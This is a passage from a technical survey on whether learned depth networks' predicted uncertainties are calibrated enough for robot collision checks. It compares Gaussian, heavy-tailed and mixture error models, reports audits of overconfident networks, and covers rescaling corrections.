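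Refuting the Gaussian takes far less data than confirming it. In the 4 m example, the Gaussian probability of a depth below 2 m is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and confirming a rate that low would take more than ten million trials. But if the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 2,000 trials would produce about three failures on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. If the errors are Gaussian, the chance of at least one failure in 2,000 trials is only 0.06%. A single genuine failure in a test of this size is therefore strong evidence against the Gaussian probability. If there are no failures, the test shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15%.

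A depth camera may not solve the shortage of data. Sixty images of 224 × 224 pixels contain three million measurements, but these are not independent trials, because the pixels of a scene share a camera, a range of depths and a scale. Deng and colleagues therefore resample whole scenes instead of pixels when they compute confidence intervals.

Correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size. The average of m measurements with pairwise correlation ρ is as precise as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If failures at any two pixels of an image have a correlation of 0.1, the image's 50,176 pixels are equivalent to only about ten independent trials, and the 60 images to about 600. With no observed failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is then roughly 0.5%, instead of the one in a million that independent pixels would give. If the images are successive frames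 of one video, they are equivalent to even fewer independent trials.

The safest approach is to count each scene as one trial and call it a failure if any relevant pixel fails. The 3/n rule then bounds the probability that a new scene of the same kind will fail, which is closer to what a robot's operator needs to know. If 3,000 independent scenes produce no failures, the bound is 0.1% per scene. Any claim of a much lower probability depends on an assumption about the tail that cannot be checked with these recordings.

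## What measurements of learned depth show

Researchers have checked the predicted uncertainty of many depth networks against recorded distances and usually found it too small, often by a factor of two or more. Few of these comparisons extend far enough into the tail to test the tiny probabilities that matter for collisions, so the shape of the tail is much less certain than the error in scale.

### Overconfident reconstruction models

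The largest comparison is an audit by Deng and colleagues of seven released networks that reconstruct 3D points from several images. They ran the networks on 13 datasets of rooms, streets, objects and rendered scenes. Six networks have two outputs to score and one has a single output, which gives 168 combinations of network, dataset and output, with about 28 billion pixels. For each pixel, they converted the network's confidence into the mean error it implies and divided the actual error by that number. For a calibrated network, this ratio would average 1.

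In the median combination, the uncertainty is off by a factor of 2.4. For the five networks trained on ground truth (measured or rendered distances), the factor is 2.8. Deng and colleagues sorted the pixels of each combination into 14 groups by confidence. A group failed if the confidence interval for its average ratio lay entirely above 1.1 or below 0.9. In all 1,224 groups that failed for the five networks, the errors were larger than the uncertainty.

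The audit also measured how many true points fell inside intervals built from the uncertainty. The errors it measures are distances between points, which cannot be negative, so the reference distribution is a gamma with a fitted shape instead of a Gaussian. The distribution of errors observed on other scenes served as a check. The table gives medians over the datasets for the five networks.

| Network | Error divided by uncertainty | The same ratio, from least to most confident pixels | Measured coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage expected from the scale error alone |
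|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.78 | 1.26 to 3.22 | 71% | 64–73% |
| MonST3R | 2.54 | 1.67 to 3.19 | 50% | 45–60% |
| CUT3R | 3.39 | 1.99 to 7.62 | 40% | 32–49% |
| St4RTrack | 3.00 | 2.31 to 6.08 | 40% | 37–54% |
| MASt3R | 5.65 | 2.14 to 15.24 | 29% | 15–33% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated by assuming that the errors follow a gamma distribution with a shape between 1 and 2, and that their mean exceeds the uncertainty by the factor in the second column. All five measured values fall within these ranges, so the low coverage is not evidence of a heavy tail.

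Heavy tails alone would raise coverage at low levels, but these five networks' intervals were too narrow at all 11 levels from 10% to 99%, and no network's 10% intervals contained more than 3% of the true points. The audit therefore shows a scale error. The tails may also be heavy, but the highest level tested was 99%.

An error of this size would make the probability of failure from a Gaussian conversion far too low. If the σ of 0.4 m for the pixel at 4 m were too small by a factor of 2.4, the true standard deviation would be 0.96 m, and the Gaussian probability of a depth below 2 m would be 0.019 instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

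The factor by which errors exceed the predicted uncertainty also grows with confidence. MASt3R's errors are about twice the predicted uncertainty where its confidence is lowest and 15 times where it is highest. In the median combination, doubling the predicted uncertainty raises the actual error by only 57%. A planner that computed failure probabilities from such an output would understate them most for the pixels with the lowest predicted uncertainty.

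An uneven scale error can look like a heavy tail when an evaluator pools the pixels. Suppose that the errors are Gaussian within each half of the pixels, but σ is too small by a factor of 1.26 in one half and 3.22 in the other, the two extremes for DUSt3R. The pooled standardised residuals then have an excess kurtosis of 1.6, about half that of a Laplace distribution.

The confidence still ranks errors reasonably well. Within an image, the median rank correlation between uncertainty and error is 0.43, and it is at least 0.10 in 166 of the 168 combinations.

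### Why the uncertainty is too small on new scenes

Deng and colleagues looked for the cause of the overconfidence by changing one condition at a time. They first ruled out incomplete training. When they resumed DUSt3R's training on one of its original datasets, the ratio of error to uncertainty fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates and stayed close to 1, but the network was still overconfident on held-out frames.

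Other networks behaved similarly. MonST3R's ratio was 1.38 on its training scenes and 2.34 on unseen scenes from the same datasets. St4RTrack's ratios were 0.98 and 6.05. The theory predicts this, since the loss gives the correct error size only for the training data.

Errors in the ground truth explain little of the overconfidence. Deng and colleagues estimated that measurement noise could account for at most 12.7% of the failing groups, and DUSt3R was just as overconfident on synthetic scenes, where the distances are exact. Scene type also had little effect. Splitting the datasets into indoor and outdoor, static and moving, or real and synthetic changed the ratio by at most a factor of 1.6.

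The treatment of scale during training mattered much more. CUT3R's training compared absolute sizes on some datasets but first rescaled each scene on others. Deng and colleagues scored all of its predictions in absolute scale and found errors 3.0 times the predicted uncertainty on the first kind of dataset and 15.6 times on the second. A network can't learn how large its errors in absolute scale are if rescaling removes them from the training loss.

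StreamVGGT learned from a teacher network's predictions instead of ground truth. Its 90% intervals contained exactly 90% of the teacher's predictions, but its errors against ground truth were 2.2 times its predicted uncertainty. Its confidence reflects only how far it is from the teacher and doesn't account for the teacher's own errors.

Deng and colleagues also tested two networks that estimate uncertainty in other ways. One of them, Marigold, is an image generator adapted to predict depth. It can produce different depth maps for the same image, and they used the spread of ten maps as its uncertainty. Intervals meant to cover 90% of pixels covered only 17 to 41%, depending on the dataset. If the errors and intervals were Gaussian, σ would be about three to eight times too small. The result is plausible because the spread leaves out any error that all ten maps share.

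UniDepth v2 learns to predict the size of its own error directly, and it is underconfident. On the ten datasets with metric ground truth, the predicted error was 3 to 34 times the actual one. Overestimating the error is also a problem, because it can make a robot stop when the space ahead is free. If the correct σ for the pixel at 4 m is 0.4 m but the network outputs 1.2 m, the computed probability of a depth below 2 m rises to 4.8%, which would stop a robot with a 3% limit.

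### Standard deviations on driving scenes

The audit's uncertainty is a mean 3D error, so its results do not directly test a σ for depth. Kim and Huang tested σ on KITTI, a driving dataset with laser-scanner depths. They evaluated 17 uncertainty estimates, mostly from self-supervised networks but also from three systems trained with measured depth, on 326 test images. None of the estimates had the right size, and the ratio of error to σ ranged from about 0.6 to 6. A ratio below 1 means that σ is too large.

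MonoProb's errors were 1.94 times its σ by the median-based estimate but 1.65 times by the root-mean-square estimate. The two differ partly because MonoProb is most overconfident where its σ is small. When σ increases tenfold, the error increases only 5.5-fold. The root-mean-square estimate gives most weight to distant pixels with a large σ, where MonoProb is less overconfident.

The fault is worst for the obstacles closest to the car. Kim and Huang divided the pixels into 20 equal groups by true depth, and in the nearest group MonoProb's errors were more than three times its σ. If an obstacle's predicted depth is five of MonoProb's σ beyond the safe distance, it is therefore at most 1.7 true standard deviations beyond it. For Gaussian errors, the probability that the obstacle is inside the safe distance is then at least 4.8%, rather than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ calculated from MonoProb's σ.

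Grouping by true depth can exaggerate this ratio, because the nearest group includes surfaces that the network wrongly placed farther away. That is unlikely to be the main cause here, because the ratio in the same group fell to 0.96 when Kim and Huang retrained σ.

The test also makes the networks look better than they would on a robot. Kim and Huang multiplied each depth map and its σ by the factor that made the map's median depth match the laser median. This is standard practice for self-supervised networks, which often cannot determine absolute scale. A robot without a laser scanner can't make this correction, so its depth estimates would have any error in overall scale in addition to the errors measured in the test.

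Geometric methods can be overconfident too. In *When 3DGS Meets Narrow Baselines*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied short phone videos in which the camera moves less than 2 cm. A geometric method tracks points through each video and calculates a depth and a σ for each one. They compared 11,142 of these depths with the phone's laser measurements, after matching the average depth in each of four videos. Only 25.9% of the laser measurements were within two standard deviations of the estimate, compared with 95.4% for a Gaussian with the correct σ.

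Coverage ranged from 11% in one video to 56% in another. If the errors were Gaussian, σ would be too small by a factor of 14 in the first video, 2.6 in the second and 6 overall. The points typically matched their positions in the images to within a quarter of a pixel, but their root-mean-square depth errors were 7 to 17% of the average depth. With so little camera movement, even a small error in the image causes a large error in depth.

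### Testing the Gaussian confidence

Sudhakar and colleagues tested the Gaussian conversion itself by training networks on NYUv2 and applying them to 100 sequences from ScanNet, another indoor dataset. The table gives the calibration error of the Gaussian confidence at the 25% limit, its quantile version, and the average Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Lower values are better in every column.

| Source of σ | Calibration error at the 25% limit | Quantile calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
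|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 0.24 | 0.19 | 4.10 |
| Dropout, ten passes | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.87 |
| Evidential regression | 0.22 | 0.16 | 3.51 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.33 |
| Variance head plus disagreement between views | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.11 |
| Ensemble plus disagreement between views | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The method in the last row runs one ensemble member per frame, and Sudhakar and colleagues consider it the best overall. A variant with a more compact ensemble had a slightly lower calibration error of 0.11.

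The figures for the variance head give a rough idea of how wrong the computed probabilities are. About 68% of its predictions are within 25% of the true depth, so about 32% fail. Its calibration error is 0.24. If the head is overconfident throughout, its average computed confidence is about 92%, and the Gaussian conversion would predict failure for only about 8% of the pixels.

Heavy tails alone cannot explain this gap. Under a Gaussian, a confidence of 92% puts the 25% limit at 1.75σ. If the errors instead followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and σ were correct, slightly more of them, 94%, would be within that limit. Either a σ that is 1.8 times too small or a bias shared by whole scenes would produce the gap. Both are plausible for a network on an unfamiliar dataset, and they cannot be told apart from the calibration error alone.

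The disagreement between views helps mainly by raising σ where the network makes large errors but predicts a small σ. It also makes σ somewhat too large where the predictions are accurate. Using the disagreement alone, Sudhakar and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.14 for Depth Anything V2, lower than that of the older network's full ensemble.

Calibration varied widely between the sequences behind these averages. On one sequence, the ensemble was well calibrated with or without the disagreement term. On another it was well calibrated only with the term, and on a third it was badly calibrated either way. A low average calibration error therefore does not guarantee that σ is reliable in the particular room where a robot is operating.

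The method failed on outdoor images of forests, cities and roads, where the networks' accuracy was close to zero. The errors were very large, but the predicted uncertainty remained low. Sudhakar and colleagues explain that the disagreement between predictions cannot exceed their range. If a network trained on rooms predicts depths that vary by only a metre, its predictions can disagree by at most a metre, even when the error is 50 m.

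### Errors that look Gaussian

The best evidence for Gaussian errors comes from aircraft landing. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate, using the Gaussian loss for both.

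Four corners have eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, which leaves two combinations of the coordinates to check the others. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, divides each remaining discrepancy by its predicted standard deviation σ, and adds up the squares. If the errors are Gaussian with the predicted σ, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

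On 1,261 validation images, the sums closely followed the chi-squared curve. This is stronger evidence than a histogram of raw errors because dividing each error by its own σ tests the scale and shape of the distribution together. The sum can also reveal a fault. When Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in the calculation, the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones.

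A sample of 1,261 images provides little information about rare errors. Under the chi-squared curve, the probability of a sum above x is exp(−x/2), so only about one image in the sample should exceed 14.3, a combined error of 3.8 standard deviations. If one image in a thousand contained a gross error, a sample of this size would have a 28% chance of containing none.

Even a moderate scale error can be hard to see in such a plot. Valentin and colleagues found the network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. If σ were too small by that much in this test, the sum would exceed 10 in about 39 of the 1,261 images instead of 8. Counting large values would reveal the difference more reliably than comparing curves.

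The test also cannot detect errors that all corners share. If the network shifts the whole runway slightly to one side, the shifted corners fit a different aircraft position, so the sum stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for further tests on real-world images. The limit would be serious for monocular depth, since most of the error can come from the overall scale of the scene.

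They explain the Gaussian shape with the central limit theorem, treating the total error as a sum of independent errors from camera noise, pixel size, lighting and the model. This is plausible for a sharp corner that the network locates to within about a pixel, but less so for monocular depth, where the errors are far from independent. Even if errors in image position were Gaussian, depth errors would not be, because depth is not a linear function of image position.

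*Depth by Poking* (2020) describes a network that learns depth from a robot's own grasps, again with a Gaussian loss. The paper compares the quantiles of the standardised residuals with those of a Gaussian and reports that the expected agreement "generally holds". Training with a Gaussian loss does not guarantee this agreement, so the result is evidence that this robot's typical errors are close to Gaussian.

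The number of grasps limits how far into the tails such a plot can reach. Even 16,000 grasps would give only about one residual beyond 4σ on average if the errors were Gaussian. The objects must also be within reach of the robot's arm, so their depths vary much less than those in a street scene.

The evidence from object detection is weaker. *SeaBird* (2024), a method for locating large vehicles in camera images, relies on a proof that assumes Gaussian depth errors. To support the assumption, it includes histograms of the depth errors of two earlier detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT, for cars in KITTI, and describes these errors as close to Gaussian.

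A histogram can rule out some alternatives to the Gaussian. The Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a peak 60% higher than a Gaussian with the same variance, which would be easy to see. But a gross error for one car in a thousand would barely change the histogram. Cars that a detector misses have no depth error, so the histogram leaves out what may be the most dangerous failures.

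The histograms also show raw errors, which should have heavy tails if errors are small for near cars and large for distant ones. If a histogram of this mixture looks Gaussian, it may be too coarse to show the tails. *SeaBird* lists the error distribution of real detectors as arbitrary and image-dependent, unlike the distribution its proof assumes.

### Signs of heavy tails

Raw depth errors can be far from Gaussian even on familiar scenes. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined the errors of the smallest Depth Anything V2 model on the 654 test images of NYUv2. After they matched the scale and offset of each prediction to the sensor depths, the average relative error was only 5.1%, but 2.7% of the pixels failed the ratio rule at a limit of 1.25.

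If the relative errors were Gaussian with a mean size of 5.1%, their standard deviation would be 6.4%. The limits of the ratio rule would then be 3.1 standard deviations below zero and 3.9 above it, so only 0.09% of pixels would fail. The observed failure rate is about 30 times as high and twice the rate for a Laplace distribution with the same mean error size.

This result shows a heavy tail only in the raw errors. The model does not predict σ, so these figures cannot show how much of the tail would remain after dividing each error by its predicted σ.

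MonoProb does have a σ, but its errors still seem heavy-tailed relative to it. Kim and Huang sorted pixels into 20 groups by σ. Across the groups, the ratio of error to σ differed from 1 by an average of 1.07 when they used medians and 2.88 when they used root mean squares. If σ is too small in every group, the average ratios are 2.07 and 3.88.

With Gaussian errors and the same scale error throughout each group, the two averages would be equal. With Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, the second would be about 1.5 times the first. Here it is 1.9 times the first, so some pixels must have much larger errors than others with a similar σ.

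The cause may still be a local scale error. A group of pixels with similar σ can include near surfaces, where σ is far too small, and more distant ones, where it is nearly right. When Kim and Huang retrained and rescaled σ, the average differences fell to 0.08 and 0.21. Much of the apparent tail therefore probably came from a σ that was large in the wrong places. Laser errors at object edges may also have contributed, especially where σ is small.

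The phone videos show that a Gaussian interval can look right even when the errors are heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a single standard deviation to the errors of each video. Intervals extending two standard deviations either side of the prediction contained 94.8% of the measured depths overall, almost the 95.4% expected for a Gaussian. Yet in three of the four videos, a few very large errors largely determined the standard deviation.

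In the video of an apple, the root-mean-square error was 16.0% of the average depth, while 90% of the points had relative errors below 8.5%. The 90th percentile was thus about half the root-mean-square error, whereas it would be 1.6 times that error for a Gaussian and 1.4 times for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The comparison is approximate because the root-mean-square error is relative to the average depth and the percentile to the depth of each point, but this can hardly explain a threefold difference. In the fourth video, the ratio was 1.6, as for a Gaussian.

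These are again raw errors, from a geometric method rather than a depth network. Zhang and colleagues kept all outliers and noted that some discrepancies may come from the laser measurements, especially at object edges. The figures therefore show that the recorded discrepancies have a heavy tail, but not what causes it.

Among the studies in this section, only *Depth by Poking* compares the quantiles of standardised depth residuals with a Gaussian's. For the others, the reader has to infer the shape of the tail from ratios, histograms or coverage up to 99%. These results are compatible with Gaussian errors beyond 3σ in one system and very heavy tails in another, so an engineer cannot use them to set the degrees of freedom for a new network.

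Even a single network's errors may follow different distributions in different scenes. Deng and colleagues calculated a scale factor for each scene from its ground truth and took the shape of the error distribution from other scenes. Coverage was then within five percentage points of the stated level in about 87% of cases. The other cases failed even though the scale was right, so the shape of the distribution also differs between scenes. A Student-t fitted to all scenes would therefore overestimate the probability of failure in some and underestimate it in others.

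Large errors also tend to occur close together in an image. The failing pixels that Ali and colleagues found on NYUv2 formed 6,325 connected regions of at least 25 pixels, about ten per image. 468 of these regions, which they attributed to surfaces without texture, contained 65% of the pixels in all the regions. That attribution is doubtful, since it agreed with annotations only slightly better than chance, but the errors are clustered whatever their cause. When a depth network fails, it often misplaces a whole patch of wall or floor at once, so thousands of wrong pixels may come from a single failure.

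## Correcting the standard deviation or replacing the Gaussian

If a network's σ is too large or too small, an engineer can correct it using recorded depths, without retraining the network. If the standardised residuals still don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the engineer can replace the Gaussian with another distribution or train a model to predict the failure directly.

### Rescaling with one constant

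The simplest correction multiplies every σ by a constant c. The engineer can choose the c that makes the recorded residuals most likely under a Gaussian. This c minimises the average of z²/(2c²) + log c, so c² is the mean of z². The engineer can also choose c to correct the median of |z| or the coverage of a particular interval. If the errors are Gaussian and every σ is wrong by the same factor, all these rules give the same constant.

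With heavy tails, different intervals require different values of c. For example, σ may be correct while the errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows what happens to Gaussian intervals in this case when the engineer chooses c to make one of them right.

| Interval used to choose c | c | Coverage of 50% interval | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
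| 50% | 0.65 | 50% | 88.7% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 0.94 | 64.7% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| 99.9% | 2.27 | 92.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The same is true of failure probabilities. For the pixel with μ = 4 m and σ = 0.4 m, the true probability of a depth below 2 m is 0.0016 under these errors. Correcting the 95% interval reduces σ to 0.375 m and moves the computed probability even further from the true value, from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying σ by 1.7 instead would give the right probability of a depth below 2 m, but the computed probability of an error above 1 m would be 14%, when the true value is 2.3%.

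Even for a single safe distance, no constant is right for every pixel. A constant of 1.7 works only where the safe distance is five predicted standard deviations away, and this gap varies from pixel to pixel.

### Power laws and monotone maps

A constant also fails when σ is more wrong for some pixels than for others. A power law can correct this if the fault changes steadily with σ:

σ′ = c · σᵇ.

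On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b, so the engineer can sort the recorded pixels into bins by σ and fit a line to the size of the error in each bin. If b = 0.65 and c = 1.34, with σ in metres, the correction triples a σ of 0.1 m to 0.30 m but increases a σ of 1 m by only about a third, to 1.34 m.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never decreases. Engineers usually apply it to the stated probabilities instead of σ. If 3% of the true depths fall below the predicted 1st percentile, the fitted curve replaces 1% with 3%. This can correct the shape of the distribution as well as its scale, but only where there are data. In the Student-t example, the curve would have to turn 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ into 0.0016, but 1,000 independent measurements would contain only one or two residuals that far out, and there are no data to fit beyond the largest recorded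 residual.

Deng and colleagues compared these corrections on the seven reconstruction networks in their audit. They fitted each correction on half of a dataset's scenes and tested it on the other half. The table gives medians over the 168 combinations of network, dataset and output.

| Correction | Uncertainty off by a factor of | Coverage of 90% intervals | Scenes with coverage within five points of 90% |
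|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 57.0% | 0% |
| One constant per network | 1.41 | 91.7% | 13.3% |
| One constant per dataset | 1.14 | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| Isotonic map of the intervals | 2.41 (unchanged) | 89.3% | 26.7% |
| Power law per dataset | 1.11 | 90.5% | 33.3% |
| One constant per scene, from its own ground truth | 1.00 | 91.4% | 86.7% |

One constant per dataset brings the average coverage almost exactly back to its target, but only about a quarter of the scenes come within five points of that target. With the power law, a third do. The Gaussian assumption does not cause the remaining misses, because the intervals use the errors measured on the calibration scenes rather than a Gaussian. The misses occur because the size of the error at a given confidence differs between scenes, and a correction that depends only on the confidence cannot account for that difference. These shares are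 coarse because the median combination has only nine test scenes.

A constant fitted to each scene's ground truth does far better, but a robot in a new room does not have that ground truth. Deng and colleagues also tried four published methods that give more weight to calibration frames whose confidence values resemble those of the new frame, but none raised the share of scenes with good coverage. For MASt3R, dividing the uncertainty by the scale that the network predicted for the frame closed about half of the gap to the per-scene constant. This suggests that some of the information captured by that constant is available without ground truth, at least for this network.

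A separate constant for each of 14 confidence bins did as well as the power law on all the measures in the table, but it made the ranking slightly worse. Two pixels on either side of a bin boundary can swap order when their bins have different constants, whereas a power law with positive b always preserves the order.

The power law transfers only partly to a new dataset. With constants fitted on the other 12 datasets, the uncertainty was still off by a factor of 1.35 in the median combination and 2.2 for MASt3R. Refitting the constants on a few scenes from the new dataset reduced MASt3R's factor to 1.18. A small set of recordings from the robot's own surroundings is therefore more useful than published constants.

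### Training the residuals to look Gaussian

Correcting the standard deviation with a single constant barely improved calibration in one test on driving scenes. In *f-Cal*, Bhatt, Mani and colleagues (2021) added a variance head to a depth network, trained it on KITTI, and measured a calibration error that compares the distribution of z with a standard Gaussian. The constant reduced this error only from 0.0239 to 0.0236, and it worsened the negative log-likelihood from 2.40 to 3.36. A constant chosen by likelihood should not make the likelihood worse on similar images, so the calibration data may have differed from the test data.

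*f-Cal* changes the training by adding a term computed over a whole batch to the usual loss, which treats each pixel separately. It repeatedly draws K standardised residuals from the batch, sums their squares, and compares the distribution of these sums with the chi-squared distribution they would follow if the residuals were standard Gaussian. Because K is more than 50, both distributions are close to Gaussian, so the loss compares only their means and variances.

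With this term the calibration error fell to 0.0007, while the root-mean-square depth error rose slightly, from 2.85 to 2.91 m. Matching the mean and variance of the sums only requires z² to average 1 and z⁴ to average 3, and many distributions meet both conditions. For example, if one residual in 289 were ±5 and the rest ±0.957, both averages would be right, but 5σ errors would be about 6,000 times as frequent as under a Gaussian. The low calibration error is therefore good evidence about typical residuals but not about the tail.

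Forcing residuals to fit the wrong distribution can also make the predictions less accurate. Bhatt and colleagues tested this on artificial images in which the network had to locate a disc. They added noise from a gamma distribution, which is skewed, and trained the network as if the noise were Gaussian. The more the noise departed from a Gaussian, the more accuracy the network lost. They suspect the same mismatch explains the loss of accuracy on KITTI.

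### Correcting σ without measured depths

All the corrections so far need true depths. Kim and Huang developed MonoCal for self-supervised networks, which people often use because they have no measured depths. It begins with a constant that comes from pairs of stereo images. A standard stereo algorithm computes a depth d for each pixel, and the constant is

c = median(|μ − d|/σ) / 0.6745.

This is the same formula as r_med, with the stereo depth in place of the true depth. The robot needs the stereo pairs only for this measurement and can run on a single camera afterwards.

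The stereo depth also has errors. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and the stereo errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the difference between the two depths has a standard deviation of 1.04 m, and the constant is 4% too large. If the stereo errors are as large as the network's, the constant is 41% too large.

On KITTI, the stereo depths were good enough for estimating the constant. For MonoProb they gave a constant of about 2.0, compared with 2.15 from laser depths, and applying it reduced the ratio of error to σ from 1.94 to 0.96. The stereo and laser constants agreed within 8% for 16 of the 17 uncertainty estimates, but they agreed less closely on two other driving datasets, Argoverse 1 and DrivingStereo. A third dataset, nuScenes, has no stereo pairs, so Kim and Huang reused the KITTI constant, and MonoProb's errors were still 1.4 times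 its σ.

Kim and Huang match the median depths here too, so the constant does not include any error in the overall scale of the scene. An engineer who uses MonoCal on a robot should add a separate term for that error.

A constant also cannot correct MonoProb's tendency to be most overconfident for nearby surfaces. MonoCal therefore retrains σ before measuring the constant. It uses the Gaussian loss, with the depth from another self-supervised network, MonoViT, as the target. The loss adjusts only σ, not the predicted depth. This training makes σ large where the two networks disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong there.

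Two networks trained in similar ways make predictions that are closer to each other than to the true depth, so the retrained σ is initially even smaller than MonoProb's. The constant then corrects its overall size. The table shows the average difference between the median-based error ratio and 1. For the groups defined by true depth, Kim and Huang first apply the best possible constant.

| Source of σ | 20 groups by σ | 20 groups by true depth |
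|---|---|---|
| MonoProb with a constant from laser depths | 0.304 | 0.194 |
| MonoProb with the stereo constant | 0.301 | 0.194 |
| MonoProb with a separate constant for each group by σ | 0.056 | 0.138 |
| Retrained σ with the stereo constant | 0.077 | 0.048 |

The third row shows why an engineer should check more than one grouping. Separate constants make σ almost perfect when the data are grouped by σ, but much of the error remains when they are grouped into near and far surfaces. The retrained σ is good in both groupings. When Kim and Huang used laser depths instead of MonoViT as the target, the two figures were 0.181 and 0.060, so measured depths gave no advantage here.

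The improvement is clearest for typical errors. The errors are 0.70 times the retrained σ by the root-mean-square estimate, so σ is now about 40% too large. Kim and Huang did not test high coverage levels or rare errors. Disagreement between the two networks also cannot reveal a mistake that both make.

### Laplace, Student-t and log-normal distributions

Once σ is the right size, the engineer can keep it and replace only the error function. If F is the cumulative distribution of the standardised residuals, the probability that the depth is below s is F((s − μ)/σ). F can be a standard formula with parameters fitted to recorded residuals.

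The Laplace distribution has the density exp(−|y − μ|/b)/(2b), where b = σ/√2. For a safe distance below the predicted depth,

P(Y < s) = ½ exp(−(μ − s)/b),

and the probability of a relative error above δ is exp(−δμ/b).

The Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom and width w has the density

p(y) = Γ((ν + 1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) √(νπ) w) · (1 + (y − μ)²/(νw²))^(−(ν + 1)/2).

Statistical software can compute the cumulative distribution of Student's t for any number of degrees of freedom ν. For ν = 3, the probability of a depth below s is half the two-sided probability given earlier, with k = (μ − s)/σ.

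At moderate distances, the exact number of degrees of freedom matters less than one might expect. The probability of a depth below 2 m for the 4 m pixel is 0.0016 with three degrees of freedom and 0.0007 with five, both thousands of times the Gaussian value. A rough estimate of ν is therefore much better than none, if the residuals have a tail of this kind. For an evidential head, the engineer can take the degrees of freedom and width directly from the network's outputs, but should still check them against recorded errors.

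The log-normal distribution has the density

p(y) = 1/(yτ√(2π)) · exp(−(ln y − m)²/(2τ²)),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of log depth. Its heavy tail is on the far side. For surfaces much nearer than predicted it gives even lower probabilities than the Gaussian, as the comparison of depth scales showed, so an engineer should not choose it to guard against collisions.

### A Gaussian with outliers

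A different model separates ordinary errors from gross ones. With probability 1 − ω the true depth is Gaussian around the prediction, and with probability ω it can be anywhere between a minimum depth L and a maximum depth H:

p(y) = (1 − ω) · N(y; μ, σ²) + ω/(H − L).

Here N is the Gaussian density. Models of laser range sensors often include such a component. In 2011, Vogiatzis and Hernández used a mixture of this kind to combine successive depth measurements from video. They estimated both the depth of each pixel and the share of its measurements that were good.

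For a safe distance between L and H,

P(Y < s) = (1 − ω) · ½[1 + erf((s − μ)/(√2σ))] + ω · (s − L)/(H − L).

Suppose that 1% of measurements are outliers, spread evenly between 0 and 10 m, and that the rest have σ = 0.4 m. For the pixel at 4 m, the probability of a depth below 2 m is then 0.002, almost all of it from the outliers. Halving σ would barely change this probability. Even with a more precise σ, the engineer still has to estimate how often gross errors occur and what depths they produce.

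A variance head trained with the Gaussian loss would combine both kinds of error into one standard deviation of 0.50 m. The Gaussian probability of a depth below 2 m would then be 0.00003, about 60 times too low. The head would also overstate the spread of ordinary errors, most of which have a standard deviation of only 0.4 m.

Some replacements for the Gaussian have lighter tails. *Efficient Probabilistic Collision Detection for Non-Gaussian Noise Distributions* (Park and Manocha, 2019) uses Gaussians cut off at a fixed distance from the mean, alone or in mixtures. The aim was to let a robot arm move through tight spaces where the usual Gaussian bound on the collision probability was too cautious. Both the mixture's bound and the single Gaussian's bound were above a Monte Carlo estimate, but the gap was 90% smaller with the mixture. However, a truncated distribution treats all errors beyond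 the cutoff as impossible. If an engineer cut off the errors of the 4 m pixel at 3σ, the calculated probability of a depth below 2 m would be zero, whatever the network's real errors.

### When the training labels contain outliers

A loss with heavier tails can help a network learn when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a network's errors are Gaussian with σ = 0.1 m, but one training label in a thousand is wrong by 5 m. The Gaussian loss leads to a σ of 0.19 m, nearly double the correct value, because it squares the 5 m error. With the Laplace loss, the wrong labels increase the scale b by only 6%.

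Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, compared networks trained with Gaussian, Laplace and evidential losses. On a noisy sine wave, they replaced up to half of the data with outliers. The Gaussian network's predictions and the evidential network's uncertainty both broke down at 10% outliers. The Laplace network was the most robust in both its predictions and its uncertainty.

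They then trained Gaussian, Laplace and evidential depth networks on 27,000 NYUv2 images with simulated sensor faults added to the labels, and tested the networks on clean labels. The faults made all three worse, but the Laplace network changed least. The evidential network lost the most depth accuracy. The Gaussian network's 95% intervals deteriorated most, according to a score that penalises both wide intervals and true depths outside them.

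The Laplace loss had no clear advantage on nine standard regression datasets without depth images, to which Nair and colleagues added no outliers. Its benefit therefore seems to depend on bad labels. The interval score also uses only the 95% level, so these tests do not show whether a Laplace distribution gives the right probability for a 5σ error.

Whether to ignore outliers depends on their cause. If the sensor produced them, a robust loss brings σ closer to the network's real errors. If the network sometimes misplaces a wall by 5 m, a loss that gives those cases less weight hides the errors that matter most for a collision. A 5 m residual looks the same in both cases, so the engineer has to check its cause before choosing the loss.

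### Comparisons on clean depth data

The Gaussian often does as well as its alternatives on the usual measures. Bergkvist and colleagues trained their event-camera networks with Gaussian, log-normal and evidential losses on two kinds of input. One divides the events at each pixel into five time slices, and the other compactly summarizes their number and timing. The table shows results on their test sequence; lower values are better.

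| Input and loss | Mean relative error | Root-mean-square error (m) | Area under the sparsification error curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five slices, Gaussian | 0.218 | 0.666 | 0.233 |
| Five slices, log-normal | 0.202 | 0.622 | 0.261 |
| Five slices, evidential | 0.176 | 0.579 | 0.237 |
| Compact summary, Gaussian | 0.218 | 0.647 | 0.215 |
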